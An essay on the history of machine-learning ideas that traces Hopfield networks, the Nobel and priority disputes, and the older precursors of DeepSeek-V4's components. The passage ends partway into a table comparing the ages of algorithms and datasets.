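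### A memory with three units

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and the weight between any two units is the same in both directions. To store a pattern, we set each weight to the product of the two units' values. For the pattern (1, 1, −1), the weight between units 1 and 2 is 1 × 1 = 1, and the other two weights are 1 × (−1) = −1. To store several patterns, we add up their weights.

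If the first value is flipped, the pattern becomes (−1, 1, −1). To update a unit, we multiply each other unit's value by the weight the two units share and add the results. A positive total sets the unit to 1, a negative total sets it to −1, and zero leaves it unchanged. Unit 1's total is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it switches back to 1. The other two units' totals are zero in the damaged pattern, so they keep their values, and the network has recovered the original pattern.

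Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the network an energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of units, where sᵢ is unit i's value and wᵢⱼ is the weight that units i and j share. The damaged pattern has an energy of 1 and the stored one has −3. Whenever a unit switches, the energy falls by twice the size of that unit's total, here 2 × 2 = 4. Since the energy can't fall forever, the network must settle. Storing a pattern also stores its mirror image, here (−1, −1, 1), because both have the same energy of −3.

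### What physicists and Amari already had

The energy formula comes from the Ising model of magnetism, which Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising analysed in a 1925 paper. Each atom in a magnet points up or down, and the energy depends on whether neighbouring atoms agree. Hopfield used the model openly. But the weights in a simple magnet are all the same, so it lacks the part of his method that lets a network store chosen patterns.

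Shun'ichi Amari published an associative memory in 1972. According to Schmidhuber, Amari's network used correlations between the patterns' values as weights, and running it on a pattern similar to a stored one recalled the stored one. Amari also extended the network to sequences of patterns. Kaoru Nakano published a related memory the same year, with three possible values per unit, and in 1974 William Little studied lasting states in a network of on-off neurons. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) concludes that it would be "historically wrong" to date associative memory or recurrent networks from Hopfield.

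Hopfield's network differs from Amari's mainly in that Hopfield updated the units one at a time, while Amari updated them all together. Schmidhuber says this hardly matters in practice, but it does matter for the proof that the network settles. Suppose two units share a weight of 1, and one is at 1 while the other is at −1. If both update together, they swap values forever. If one updates first, it takes the other's value and the network settles. Hopfield's energy argument guarantees that a network of any size will settle when its units update one at a time.

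Hopfield republished Amari's storage method and added a proof that recall settles into a stable state, along with an analysis of how many patterns the network can store. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes Hopfield as building on Amari "unknowingly". Schmidhuber points out that Hopfield cited two Amari papers from 1977 and 1978, but those were on a different topic and don't show that Hopfield had read Amari's 1972 paper. On the present evidence, the storage method was probably a rediscovery ten years later, and the convergence proof was new.

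### The 2024 Nobel Prize

The Nobel Committee for Physics, in *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), credited Hopfield with showing that large collections of simple neurons can compute, just as large collections of atoms can form a magnet. Physicists could then use their existing mathematics of disordered magnets to calculate the network's storage capacity. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) goes further and calls Hopfield's 1982 paper the major force that ended a long slump in neural-network research.

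Hinton's share rests largely on the Boltzmann machine, an extension of Hopfield's network. It gives each state a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T acts as a temperature. With T equal to 1, the stored pattern in the example is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the damaged one. The machine can also learn weights for hidden units. The committee admits that the machine had limited practical use at first, but a simplified version helped Hinton's group train deep networks one layer at a time in 2006. Other methods later replaced that procedure as well.

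Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in March 2025, in a reply to a seminar announcement by Bradford (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*. He complains that even a 2007 survey article by Hopfield left out Amari's 1972 paper. Against Hinton, he cites the Ukrainian researchers Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained deep networks layer by layer from 1965 and had reached eight layers by 1971. Hinton's 2006 method also trained networks layer by layer, but it first did so without any known answers, whereas Ivakhnenko and Lapa fitted each layer to them. Schmidhuber also argues that today's AI depends on backpropagation and not on physics-inspired networks. That seems largely right, since current systems mostly work differently from the prizewinning networks. The committee's case is therefore a historical one, that those networks helped to revive the field.

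The committee credited some precursors more fully than others. It wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cited Linnainmaa and Werbos. This weakens the objection by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* that the citation seemed to honour Hinton for inventing backpropagation. But the committee cited Amari, Nakano and Little only together, in one sentence about magnetic models, and did not describe their work.

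Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of brain modelling, made a separate claim on a neuroscience mailing list that October. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he said that between 1967 and 1972 he had published the equations of Hopfield's 1984 network, which has continuous values instead of on-off ones. He and Michael Cohen had also published an energy-like function for it in 1983. The physicist Sara Solla answered that Hopfield's first paper appeared in April 1982, months before the journal received Cohen and Grossberg's, and that Hopfield's had 27,946 citations to their 3,344. Grossberg replied that "there is a difference between discovery and marketing" and that he and Cohen had first submitted their paper in 1980, to a journal that closed.

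Grossberg is right that citation counts can't settle who was first, because they measure influence. But an unpublished submission doesn't establish priority either. Hopfield was the first to publish the energy argument for on-off units, and Cohen and Grossberg were the first to publish the continuous version.

### Inventors and popularizers

Schmidhuber has made the same complaint for more than a decade. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reviewed deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, he objected that they cited one another heavily while neglecting the field's pioneers. The three later shared the 2018 Turing Award. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) offered a point-by-point critique of the award's justification and of the lecture the winners published in 2021. The omissions he listed included Amari's 1967 work on gradient descent, Kunihiko Fukushima's 1969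 unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and Fukushima's early convolutional network from 1979, which scans a picture with the same small set of weights everywhere.

Under his rule for crediting inventors and popularizers, people who accidentally republish earlier work should print a correction and cite the original from then on. He calls such accidents "unintentional plagiarism", an unfortunate term because most readers take plagiarism to mean copying. The duty is reasonable and takes very little effort. Marcus quotes a good analogy from Grossberg, that Voltaire made Newton's discoveries famous on the Continent but they were still Newton's.

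Wadhwa takes the opposing view, that refining, scaling and executing an idea matter more than having it first. His example is Tesla, which made electric cars desirable a century after their invention. Hinton made a modest version of this argument in the Honda Prize dispute, when he claimed credit for demonstrating what backpropagation could learn but not for inventing it.

These positions conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests, because one can cite Amari and still give Hopfield a prize. The labels "inventor" and "popularizer" are a harder problem, because neither fits someone who adds a new part to an old idea. Hopfield did more than popularize, since he proved something that Amari hadn't, and so did Goodfellow's group, which worked out how to train a generator against a classifier on real data. Credit would be easier to assign part by part, for instance by crediting Amari with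 the storage rule and Hopfield with the convergence proof.

In June 2026 Schmidhuber collected his claims in an essay, "Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom". It covers GANs, Transformers, residual connections and distillation (training one network to imitate another). David Ha of the Tokyo company Sakana AI wrote in the preface that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months of 1991. Ha's endorsement is not entirely independent, because the company hired Schmidhuber as chief scientific advisor in September. Its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), called Amari the true pioneer of Hopfield networks. Maier, who reviewed the essay sympathetically, found that its individual claims were not new. He accepted that Goodfellow's group didn't invent the general adversarial idea, but credited them with a formulation that other researchers could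 reproduce and adopt.

Schmidhuber also applies different standards to different precursors. He rejects Lang and Witbrock's 1988 shortcuts as residual connections, even though ResNet's equation is a special case of theirs, but he counts his own 1990 system as the origin of GANs, arguing that a GAN is a special case of it. If a general design gets credit for all its special cases, Lang and Witbrock have a claim to residual connections, but if credit depends on the later, specific choice, credit for the GAN belongs to the 2014 paper, or perhaps to Niemitalo's blog post.

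## How old the parts of a current language model are

Researchers mostly argue over who had an idea first when the idea has become famous and someone feels denied credit, so the well-known disputes are a biased sample of the field's ideas. The parts of a single current model are a fairer sample, because its engineers chose them for their usefulness, not their history. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a suitable example because it cites a source for most of the parts it names. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, which anyone can download.

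DeepSeek's model is no longer the largest open model. According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is. But the parts of DeepSeek's model are fairly typical. The announcement of the slightly older Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes much the same approach to experts, optimizer and low-precision weights, though with a different kind of attention.

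### Mixture of experts

Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights sit in small networks called experts. Each layer has 384 of them, and a router selects six for each token. One further expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 49 billion weights per token, about 3% of the total. The selected experts contribute

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert's output and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it skips.

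Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991 in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. John Hampshire and Alex Waibel had already combined networks in a similar way in 1989, but only for tasks where people knew in advance how to divide the work among the networks. The 1991 method learned how to divide it.

The group also argued against training on the error of the blended output. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 6 and 13. The blend is 9.5, so training pushes both experts up, including the one that is already too high. The group instead compared each expert with the right answer d separately:

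E = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

Here oᵢ is expert i's output. Both experts now move towards 10. The nearer one gets a push about 25 times as strong, so it comes to specialise in such cases. On a small vowel-recognition task, these mixtures matched the accuracy of ordinary networks after about half as many passes through the data.

The 1991 design saved no computation during training, because every expert ran on every input. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts with the highest router scores, which let them train models of up to 137 billion weights. They trained on the error of the experts' blended output, which the 1991 paper had argued against. Both methods learn how to divide work among experts, but their training rules differ. Hinton co-wrote both papers, so the 2017 method is a descendant of the 1991 design, not a rediscovery of it.

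Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which then learn faster and attract even more tokens. DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score and lowers that bias when the expert is overloaded. Duane DeSieno published a very similar remedy in 1988 for networks whose units compete to respond, and called it a "conscience". His formula sets the bias from each unit's share of wins, while DeepSeek's raises or lowers it by a small fixed amount. *DeepSeek-V4* cites only papers from 2024 for the method, so the method's designers may not have known of DeSieno's work.

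Models have since become much sparser. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) begins its comparison with Google's GShard, which used two experts per token in 2020. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed formula assigns experts to each token based on which token it is. Those layers still save computation, as in 2017, but no longer use the learned routing of 1991.

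### Distillation

Distillation trains one network to imitate another. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a pair of recurrent networks in which the higher one received only the inputs that the lower one had failed to predict. He then trained the lower network to reproduce the higher one's internal values as well as make its own predictions, to transfer what the higher one had learned.

In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used large collections of models to label artificial examples, then trained one small network on the labels. That network could be a thousand times smaller and faster than the collection, with little loss of accuracy.

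Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015 and added a temperature, T, to the softmax that turns the teacher's scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a teacher network is given a handwritten 2 and scores the digits 2, 3 and 7 at 5, 2 and 0. With the temperature T at 1, the 2 gets about 95% of the probability, and the student learns little more than the right answer. With T at 5, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, and the student also learns that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger network, which made 67. In another run, the student's training examples included no 3s, but it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single bias was adjusted.

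Hinton's group cited the 2006 paper, so distillation in its current form builds on earlier work rather than rediscovering it. Schmidhuber's design shares the principle, but it matched internal values instead of output probabilities, and he wanted to lengthen the network's memory rather than reduce the compute a model needs.

DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used distillation to merge them into one. The student writes its own answers, and the teachers supply probabilities for each next token. The loss for one teacher is

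Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

If a teacher considers two answers equally good and the student always gives the first, this loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It would be infinite if the roles of student and teacher were swapped, as in the 2015 method. The finite loss lets the student settle on one good answer without copying everything its teachers might write. Stéphane Ross and colleagues used the same principle in 2011 to train game-playing programs, asking an expert for the right move in situations the programs themselves had got into.

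### From Adam to Muon

An optimizer turns the gradient into a change of weights. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by

Δw = −η m / √v

where η is the step size. A weight whose gradient is always 100 and one whose gradient is always 0.01 both move by η at each step. The averaging in m is a form of Boris Polyak's momentum from 1964. The division comes from RMSProp, which Hinton presented in a 2012 lecture. If we stop averaging the gradient, Adam becomes RMSProp apart from a correction that matters in the first steps. Kingma and Ba cited RMSProp.

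DeepSeek uses a version of Adam called AdamW for a few parts, including the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back. In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter noticed that common software shrank weights towards zero in a way that interfered with Adam's division. Their fix restored a formula that Stephen Hanson and Lorien Pratt had published in 1988.

DeepSeek uses Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, for most of its weights. Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix rather than treating each weight separately, as Adam does. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space in certain directions. Muon takes the running average of the gradient and sets all its singular values to about 1. If the average has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.03), the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weak direction gets as large a step as the strong one.

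Computing singular values exactly is slow on GPUs. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeats a few matrix multiplications that change every singular value s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek first takes eight steps with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The first four raise a value of 0.01 to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and then 1.09. The values then stay around 1, and two more steps with gentler coefficients bring them very close to 1. Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published a polynomial of the same form in 1971, with a = 1.875, b = −1.25 and c = 0.375.

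The optimizer, Muon, also has a close ancestor. In 2015 David Carlson, Volkan Cevher and Lawrence Carin trained Boltzmann machines with "stochastic spectral descent", which steps in the same direction as Muon would without its running average, but by a different distance. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse discussed this family of methods in September 2024 and then helped write up Muon, so Muon is connected to the earlier work.

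Muon spread quickly. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a trillion-weight model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified Muon and no sudden jumps in the loss. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) describes Muon as widely used for mixture-of-experts large language models, but found it unstable in image models unless the weights were kept from growing.

### Rewards for checked answers

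DeepSeek trained its specialists by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. In tasks such as mathematics and coding, simple rules or test cases can decide whether an answer is right. The underlying rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams, one of the authors of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published in full in 1992:

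Δw = η (r − b) × ∇ log p(answer)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the last factor is the direction that makes the answer more probable. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, dates from 2024. It samples several answers to the same question and replaces r − b with

(r − average reward) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO converts these to 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question provides no training signal. GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model. Without that limit, it is REINFORCE with the average reward as the baseline and a step size that varies by question.

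Rewarding a language system for verifiably correct answers also predates reasoning models. In 2017 Victor Zhong and colleagues trained a network to turn questions into database queries and rewarded it when the query returned the right result. This raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 59.4%. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a similar reward had raised an earlier model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

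The models changed in those eight years, while the rule stayed almost the same. REINFORCE can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes, and the 2025 model could solve some of the problems from the start. DeepSeek's comparison with a smaller model, of 32 billion weights, also suggests that the starting model matters. Reinforcement learning raised its score only to 47.0%, while distillation from the large model raised the score of a network of the same size to 72.6%.

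### The whole list

Several of the smaller parts come from outside machine learning. DeepSeek replaces the single residual path with four parallel ones and mixes them at every layer. Each row and column of the mixing matrix must sum to 1, which keeps the signal from growing. To achieve this, the program divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, after papers from the 1960s, but the telephone engineer J. Kruithof used it in 1937 to forecast traffic between exchanges.

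A current language model splits text into tokens using a method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of symbols. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 to compress files, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted it for translation in 2015, citing Gage. The attention sink adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax formula so that the attention weights can sum to less than 1. Economists such as Steven Berry used the same formula in the 1990s to model the choices of shoppers who may buy nothing.

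Other matches are looser. David Heeger proposed in 1992 that a visual neuron's response depends on its input divided by the activity of its neighbours. Biao Zhang and Sennrich's 2019 normalization similarly divides each value by the typical size of all the values. Emile Fiesler and colleagues trained networks with coarsely rounded weights in 1990, for optical computers that could represent only a few levels of brightness. Benoit Jacob and colleagues made a similar procedure standard in 2018 for running networks on phones. DeepSeek marks a word's position by rotating its query and key, a method Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. Benyou Wang and colleagues had represented position by rotating complex numbers two years earlier. The model also learns to predict more than one token ahead, as Weizhen Qi and colleagues' network did in 2020 and Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues' did at larger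 scale in 2024.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Schmidhuber traces multiplicative gates to Ivakhnenko and Lapa's 1965 networks. DeepSeek's gated layers follow a 2020 design by Shazeer.

| Part | Earliest known form | Work behind its current use | Lag in years | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Kelley, 1960 | Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | 26 | Same computation |
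| Tokens from merged pairs | Gage, 1994 | Sennrich and colleagues, 2015 | 21 | Same computation |
| Attention | Nadaraya and Watson, 1964 | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | 53 | Special case |
| Attention sink | Berry, 1994 | OpenAI, 2025 | 31 | Same computation |
| Rotated positions | Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Su and colleagues, 2021 | 2 | Shared principle |
| Residual connections | Lang and Witbrock, 1988 | He and colleagues, 2015 | 27 | Special case |
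| Balanced mixing of paths | Kruithof, 1937 | DeepSeek, 2026 | 89 | Same computation |
| Normalization | Heeger, 1992 | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | 27 | Shared principle |
| Gated layers | Ivakhnenko and Lapa, 1965 | Shazeer, 2020 | 55 | Shared principle |
| Mixture of experts | Jacobs and colleagues, 1991 | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | 26 | Shared principle |
| Bias to balance experts | DeSieno, 1988 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 36 | Shared principle |
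| Predicting several tokens | Qi and colleagues, 2020 | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | Shared principle |
| Adam | RMSProp, 2012 | Kingma and Ba, 2014 | 2 | Special case |
| Muon | Carlson and colleagues, 2015 | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | Special case, apart from step length |
| Low-precision training | Fiesler and colleagues, 1990 | Jacob and colleagues, 2018 | 28 | Shared principle |
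| Distillation | Schmidhuber, 1991 | Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | 24 | Shared principle |
| Learning from checked answers | Williams, 1992 | DeepSeek, 2025 | 33 | Special case |

The median lag is 27 years, even if we drop the eight rows where the older and newer work share only a principle. Individual lags depend much more on which earlier work we count from. For example, the lag for Shazeer's gated layer falls from 55 years to four if we count from 2016, when Yann Dauphin and colleagues published a far more similar layer, instead of from 1965. Most of the later researchers knew the earlier work or something descended from it. Backpropagation is the only row that clearly passes the strict test for a rediscovery.

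### Step-by-step prompts

When DeepSeek tests its models on mathematics, it adds a request to "reason step by step". This technique is usually credited to a January 2022 paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and their largest model's score on school word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain depended strongly on model size, and the same prompts did nothing for a model with 8 billion weights.

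Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, seem to have found the trick about 18 months earlier. Gwern dates it to July 2020, when players on the forum 4chan and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid got characters in the game to work through arithmetic one step at a time. Zachary Robertson discussed the approach on the forum LessWrong that month. The dates support the players' claim, but the players shared hand-picked successes and didn't count failures, so nobody could tell how much the trick helped or for which models.

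The idea was also in the research literature by February 2021, when Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested that sentence in May 2022 and credited its source. With it, the model solved 72.2% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 78.7% using their own "Let's think step by step" and 17.7% with no such prompt. The players therefore have a good claim to the discovery, and Wei's group has a good claim to the first careful measurement of it in large models.

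### Scaling laws before 2020

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. Corinna Cortes, Sara Solla and three colleagues at Bell Labs had one for data in 1993. They wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole data set, and they assumed that with n training examples

test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − b/n^α

The average of the two errors is then a, and half the gap between them is b/n^α. Suppose the test error is 8% and the training error is 2% at 1,000 examples. Then a is 5% and half the gap is 3%. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much data shrinks that 3% to 0.3%, so the predicted test error is 5.3%. The group predicted from small training runs on handwritten digits which of two networks would do better on the full set.

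Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found similar curves in 2017 for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. They noticed that better designs lowered the curves but hardly changed their slopes.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI cited that work in 2020. They found that a language model's loss falls as the number of weights to the power −0.076, so ten times as many weights lower it by about 16%. Their trends covered up to seven orders of magnitude. In the 1993 formula, the error can't fall below the constant a, because the network stays the same size. Kaplan's group let the size grow too, and worked out how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data. That question was their main addition, since the power law came from earlier work. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the group's answer favoured size too heavily.

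Developers now measure new designs against such curves. Moonshot AI says the changes in Kimi K3 made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. On Kaplan's curve for compute, which has an exponent of −0.05, that gain would lower the loss by 4% or 5%.

### What has no close ancestor

The part most likely to be new is in-context learning at scale, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported it for GPT-3 in 2020. The model added three-digit numbers correctly 34.2% of the time with no examples and 80.4% with a few dozen. DeepSeek still relies on this ability to test models that have been through only the first stage of training, with up to 25 examples in the prompt.

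Some older systems also learn from their input while their weights stay fixed. In 2001 Hochreiter and two colleagues trained an LSTM on many different quadratic functions, after which it could learn a new one from a few dozen examples. But they had trained it for that purpose, whereas GPT-3 had only been trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. File compressors from the 1980s also adapt to the text they are reading. One that reads "sea: mer, cat: chat" several times will predict "chat" after "cat", but it can't translate a word it hasn't seen.

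The closest precursor is OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which would summarise an article if someone typed "TL;DR:" after it. Brown's group argued that ordinary text contains many implicit tasks, such as lists of questions with answers, so learning to predict it is partly learning to learn. This makes the result easier to understand in hindsight, but no known paper from before GPT-2 predicted that next-token training alone would produce such a general ability.

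DeepSeek's own candidate for a new idea is more modest. The company's engineers stopped sudden jumps in the training loss by using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* states that nobody fully understands why this works. The method looks new as a way to route tokens, but it shares a principle with DeepMind's Atari-playing programs of the 2010s, which also used an older copy of a network to break a feedback loop.

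The search behind these judgements covered the works that DeepSeek cites and the better-known English-language literature on related methods. It did not cover patents, theses or papers in other languages, and Linnainmaa's and Hochreiter's results both first appeared in student theses that weren't in English. An old paper can contain an equation decades before anyone has the computers to use it. An older source for in-context learning could also turn up, but it would have to contain evidence from a large model trained on ordinary text, and nobody could have built one much before 2018.

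## Why known ideas waited for decades

Many of the ideas in DeepSeek's model were published decades before anyone put them to their current use. Obscurity explains some delays, such as the neglect of Linnainmaa's thesis. But engineers built, sold and kept improving convolutional networks for more than twenty years before AlexNet made them famous in 2012, so obscurity can't explain that delay. Both the early and the late networks are well documented, so we can work out roughly what the early ones lacked.

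### From Fukushima to AlexNet

A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, called a filter, across a whole image. Take a single row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and a filter with weights −1 and 1. At each position, the layer multiplies two neighbouring pixels by the weights and adds the results, which gives 0, 5, 0, 0. The 5 marks the edge between dark and bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so does the 5, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. An ordinary layer between the same five inputs and four outputs would need 20 weights instead of two.

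Fukushima published the basic design of convolutional networks in 1979, with convolutional layers followed by layers that shrink the picture, but he did not train it with backpropagation. In 1987 Alex Waibel applied backpropagation to "time-delay" networks, which slide a filter along a speech recording. In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues trained two-dimensional networks to recognise characters. These dates come from a timeline by Schmidhuber that the cryptocurrency company OKX reposted.

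Yann LeCun, Bernhard Boser and colleagues at Bell Labs followed in 1989. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* described a network that read digits from American postcodes. Each filter in its first layer applied the same weights to patches of 5 by 5 pixels at 576 positions, so the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. It misread 3.4% of the test digits. The group compared its design to Fukushima's and named backpropagation as the notable difference, so it was building on his work rather than rediscovering it. The paper cites neither Waibel nor Zhang, and the three projects may have been a multiple discovery.

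Convolutional networks then went into everyday use. A cheque reader that LeCun helped to develop processed more than 10% of all American cheques in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Active Archives. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's lab won several contests with convolutional networks running on GPUs. In one contest, their system misidentified about 0.5% of traffic signs, compared with about 1.2% for human volunteers.

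AlexNet won the much broader ImageNet contest a year later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which a journal reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

### Almost three million times as much arithmetic

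| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 9,840 | 1.2 million | 120 |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 | 590 |
| Separate weights | 2,578 | 60 million | 23,000 |
| Training operations | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 million |
| Hardware | One Sun workstation | Two GPUs | |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | About 2 |

The operation counts are estimates based on layer sizes. For each image, each connection takes two operations in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass, for a total of about six. Training the digit reader therefore took about 98,442 connections × 6 operations × 9,840 images × 30 passes through the training set. AlexNet had about 720 million connections and went through its training images about 90 times.

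Dividing the number of training operations by the training time gives about 670,000 operations a second in 1989 and about a trillion in 2012. At the 1989 speed, AlexNet would have taken about 22,000 years to train.

Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, accounts for a factor of about 3,000 over that period. The remaining factor of about 500 came from faster clocks, better software and above all the switch to GPUs, which do hundreds of simple calculations at once. Without that factor of 500, training would have taken more than seven years instead of less than a week.

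### Which ingredient was missing?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the Anna Karenina principle to computing, arguing that a breakthrough fails if any one of many necessary conditions is missing. Convolutional networks could have been delayed by a lack of compute, labelled data, a companion technique, usable software or people willing to believe in them. To separate these explanations, we need cases where one condition changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

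Handwritten digit recognition is a good test of how much compute mattered. The standard dataset, MNIST, had been available since the late 1990s. In 2010 Cireşan's group set a new record on it by training an ordinary network, without convolutions, using plain backpropagation on a GPU. They also used distorted copies of the digits, a technique from 1990. Schmidhuber concluded in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that exploiting modern hardware had mattered more than new algorithms, which seems right for this record.

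Another experiment tests technique and data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of LeCun's 1989 digit networks and cut its errors by 60% with later methods, without making it any larger. The later methods included dropout, which switches off random units during training, and slightly shifted copies of the images. Karpathy also tried a larger training set. These are the shares of test digits that each version got wrong:

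| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The later methods helped more than training on seven times as much data did. They needed about four times as much computation, or 12 days on the original workstation, while the extra data needed about 30 times as much. LeCun's group could have used the methods in 1989 if anyone had known about them. Part of the delay in reading digits therefore came from missing know-how.

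For photographs, however, no companion technique known today would have been enough. Ho and colleagues also cite a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that by 2019, better methods could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. Even with all those methods, the 1989 workstation would have needed about 500 years to reach that accuracy.

Labelled data mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Earlier collections of labelled photographs had tens of thousands of images. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that even 1.2 million weren't enough to keep such a large network from memorizing its training set, so they added shifted and mirrored copies. Without these, they wrote, they would have had to use a much smaller network. More compute would therefore have been of limited use without more images, and vice versa.

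AlexNet's other techniques contributed less than either. Units that replace negative numbers with zero, which Fukushima had used in 1969, made training several times faster. At the rate hardware was improving, a speedup of that size would have shortened the twenty-year wait by only a few years. Dropout was new in 2012 and reduced overfitting, but it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Poor software slowed neural network research but didn't stop it. Hooker points out that AI students were long expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited logic but were awkward for neural networks, and that good neural network tools became common only in the 2000s. Determined teams could get around this. LeCun's group had its own simulator by 1989, and Krizhevsky's group wrote its own GPU code. But the lack of tools probably kept others from trying.

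Disbelief in neural networks fits the last few years of the delay better than the earlier ones. In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Unlike the early dismissals of backpropagation, that rejection came after decades of working examples. But LeCun, Hinton and Schmidhuber believed in neural networks throughout, and they could not produce AlexNet in 1995 either. Researchers had run neural networks on GPUs since 2004, and from then on more believers might have bought more GPUs and labelled more photographs sooner.

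Compute is the best single explanation for AlexNet's timing, but people use it too readily. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) attributes the 26 years between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet to the wait for computing power. Yet a 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *From the archives* had already credited "low-cost memory, greater computer power" and better learning rules for the neural-network revival of the 1980s. Because computers keep getting more powerful, this explanation could be given for a success in any year, so it needs a calculation like the one above to support it.

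### Six breakthroughs and their datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that known ideas usually had to wait for data. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six celebrated results.

| Result | Main algorithm | Age in years | Main dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
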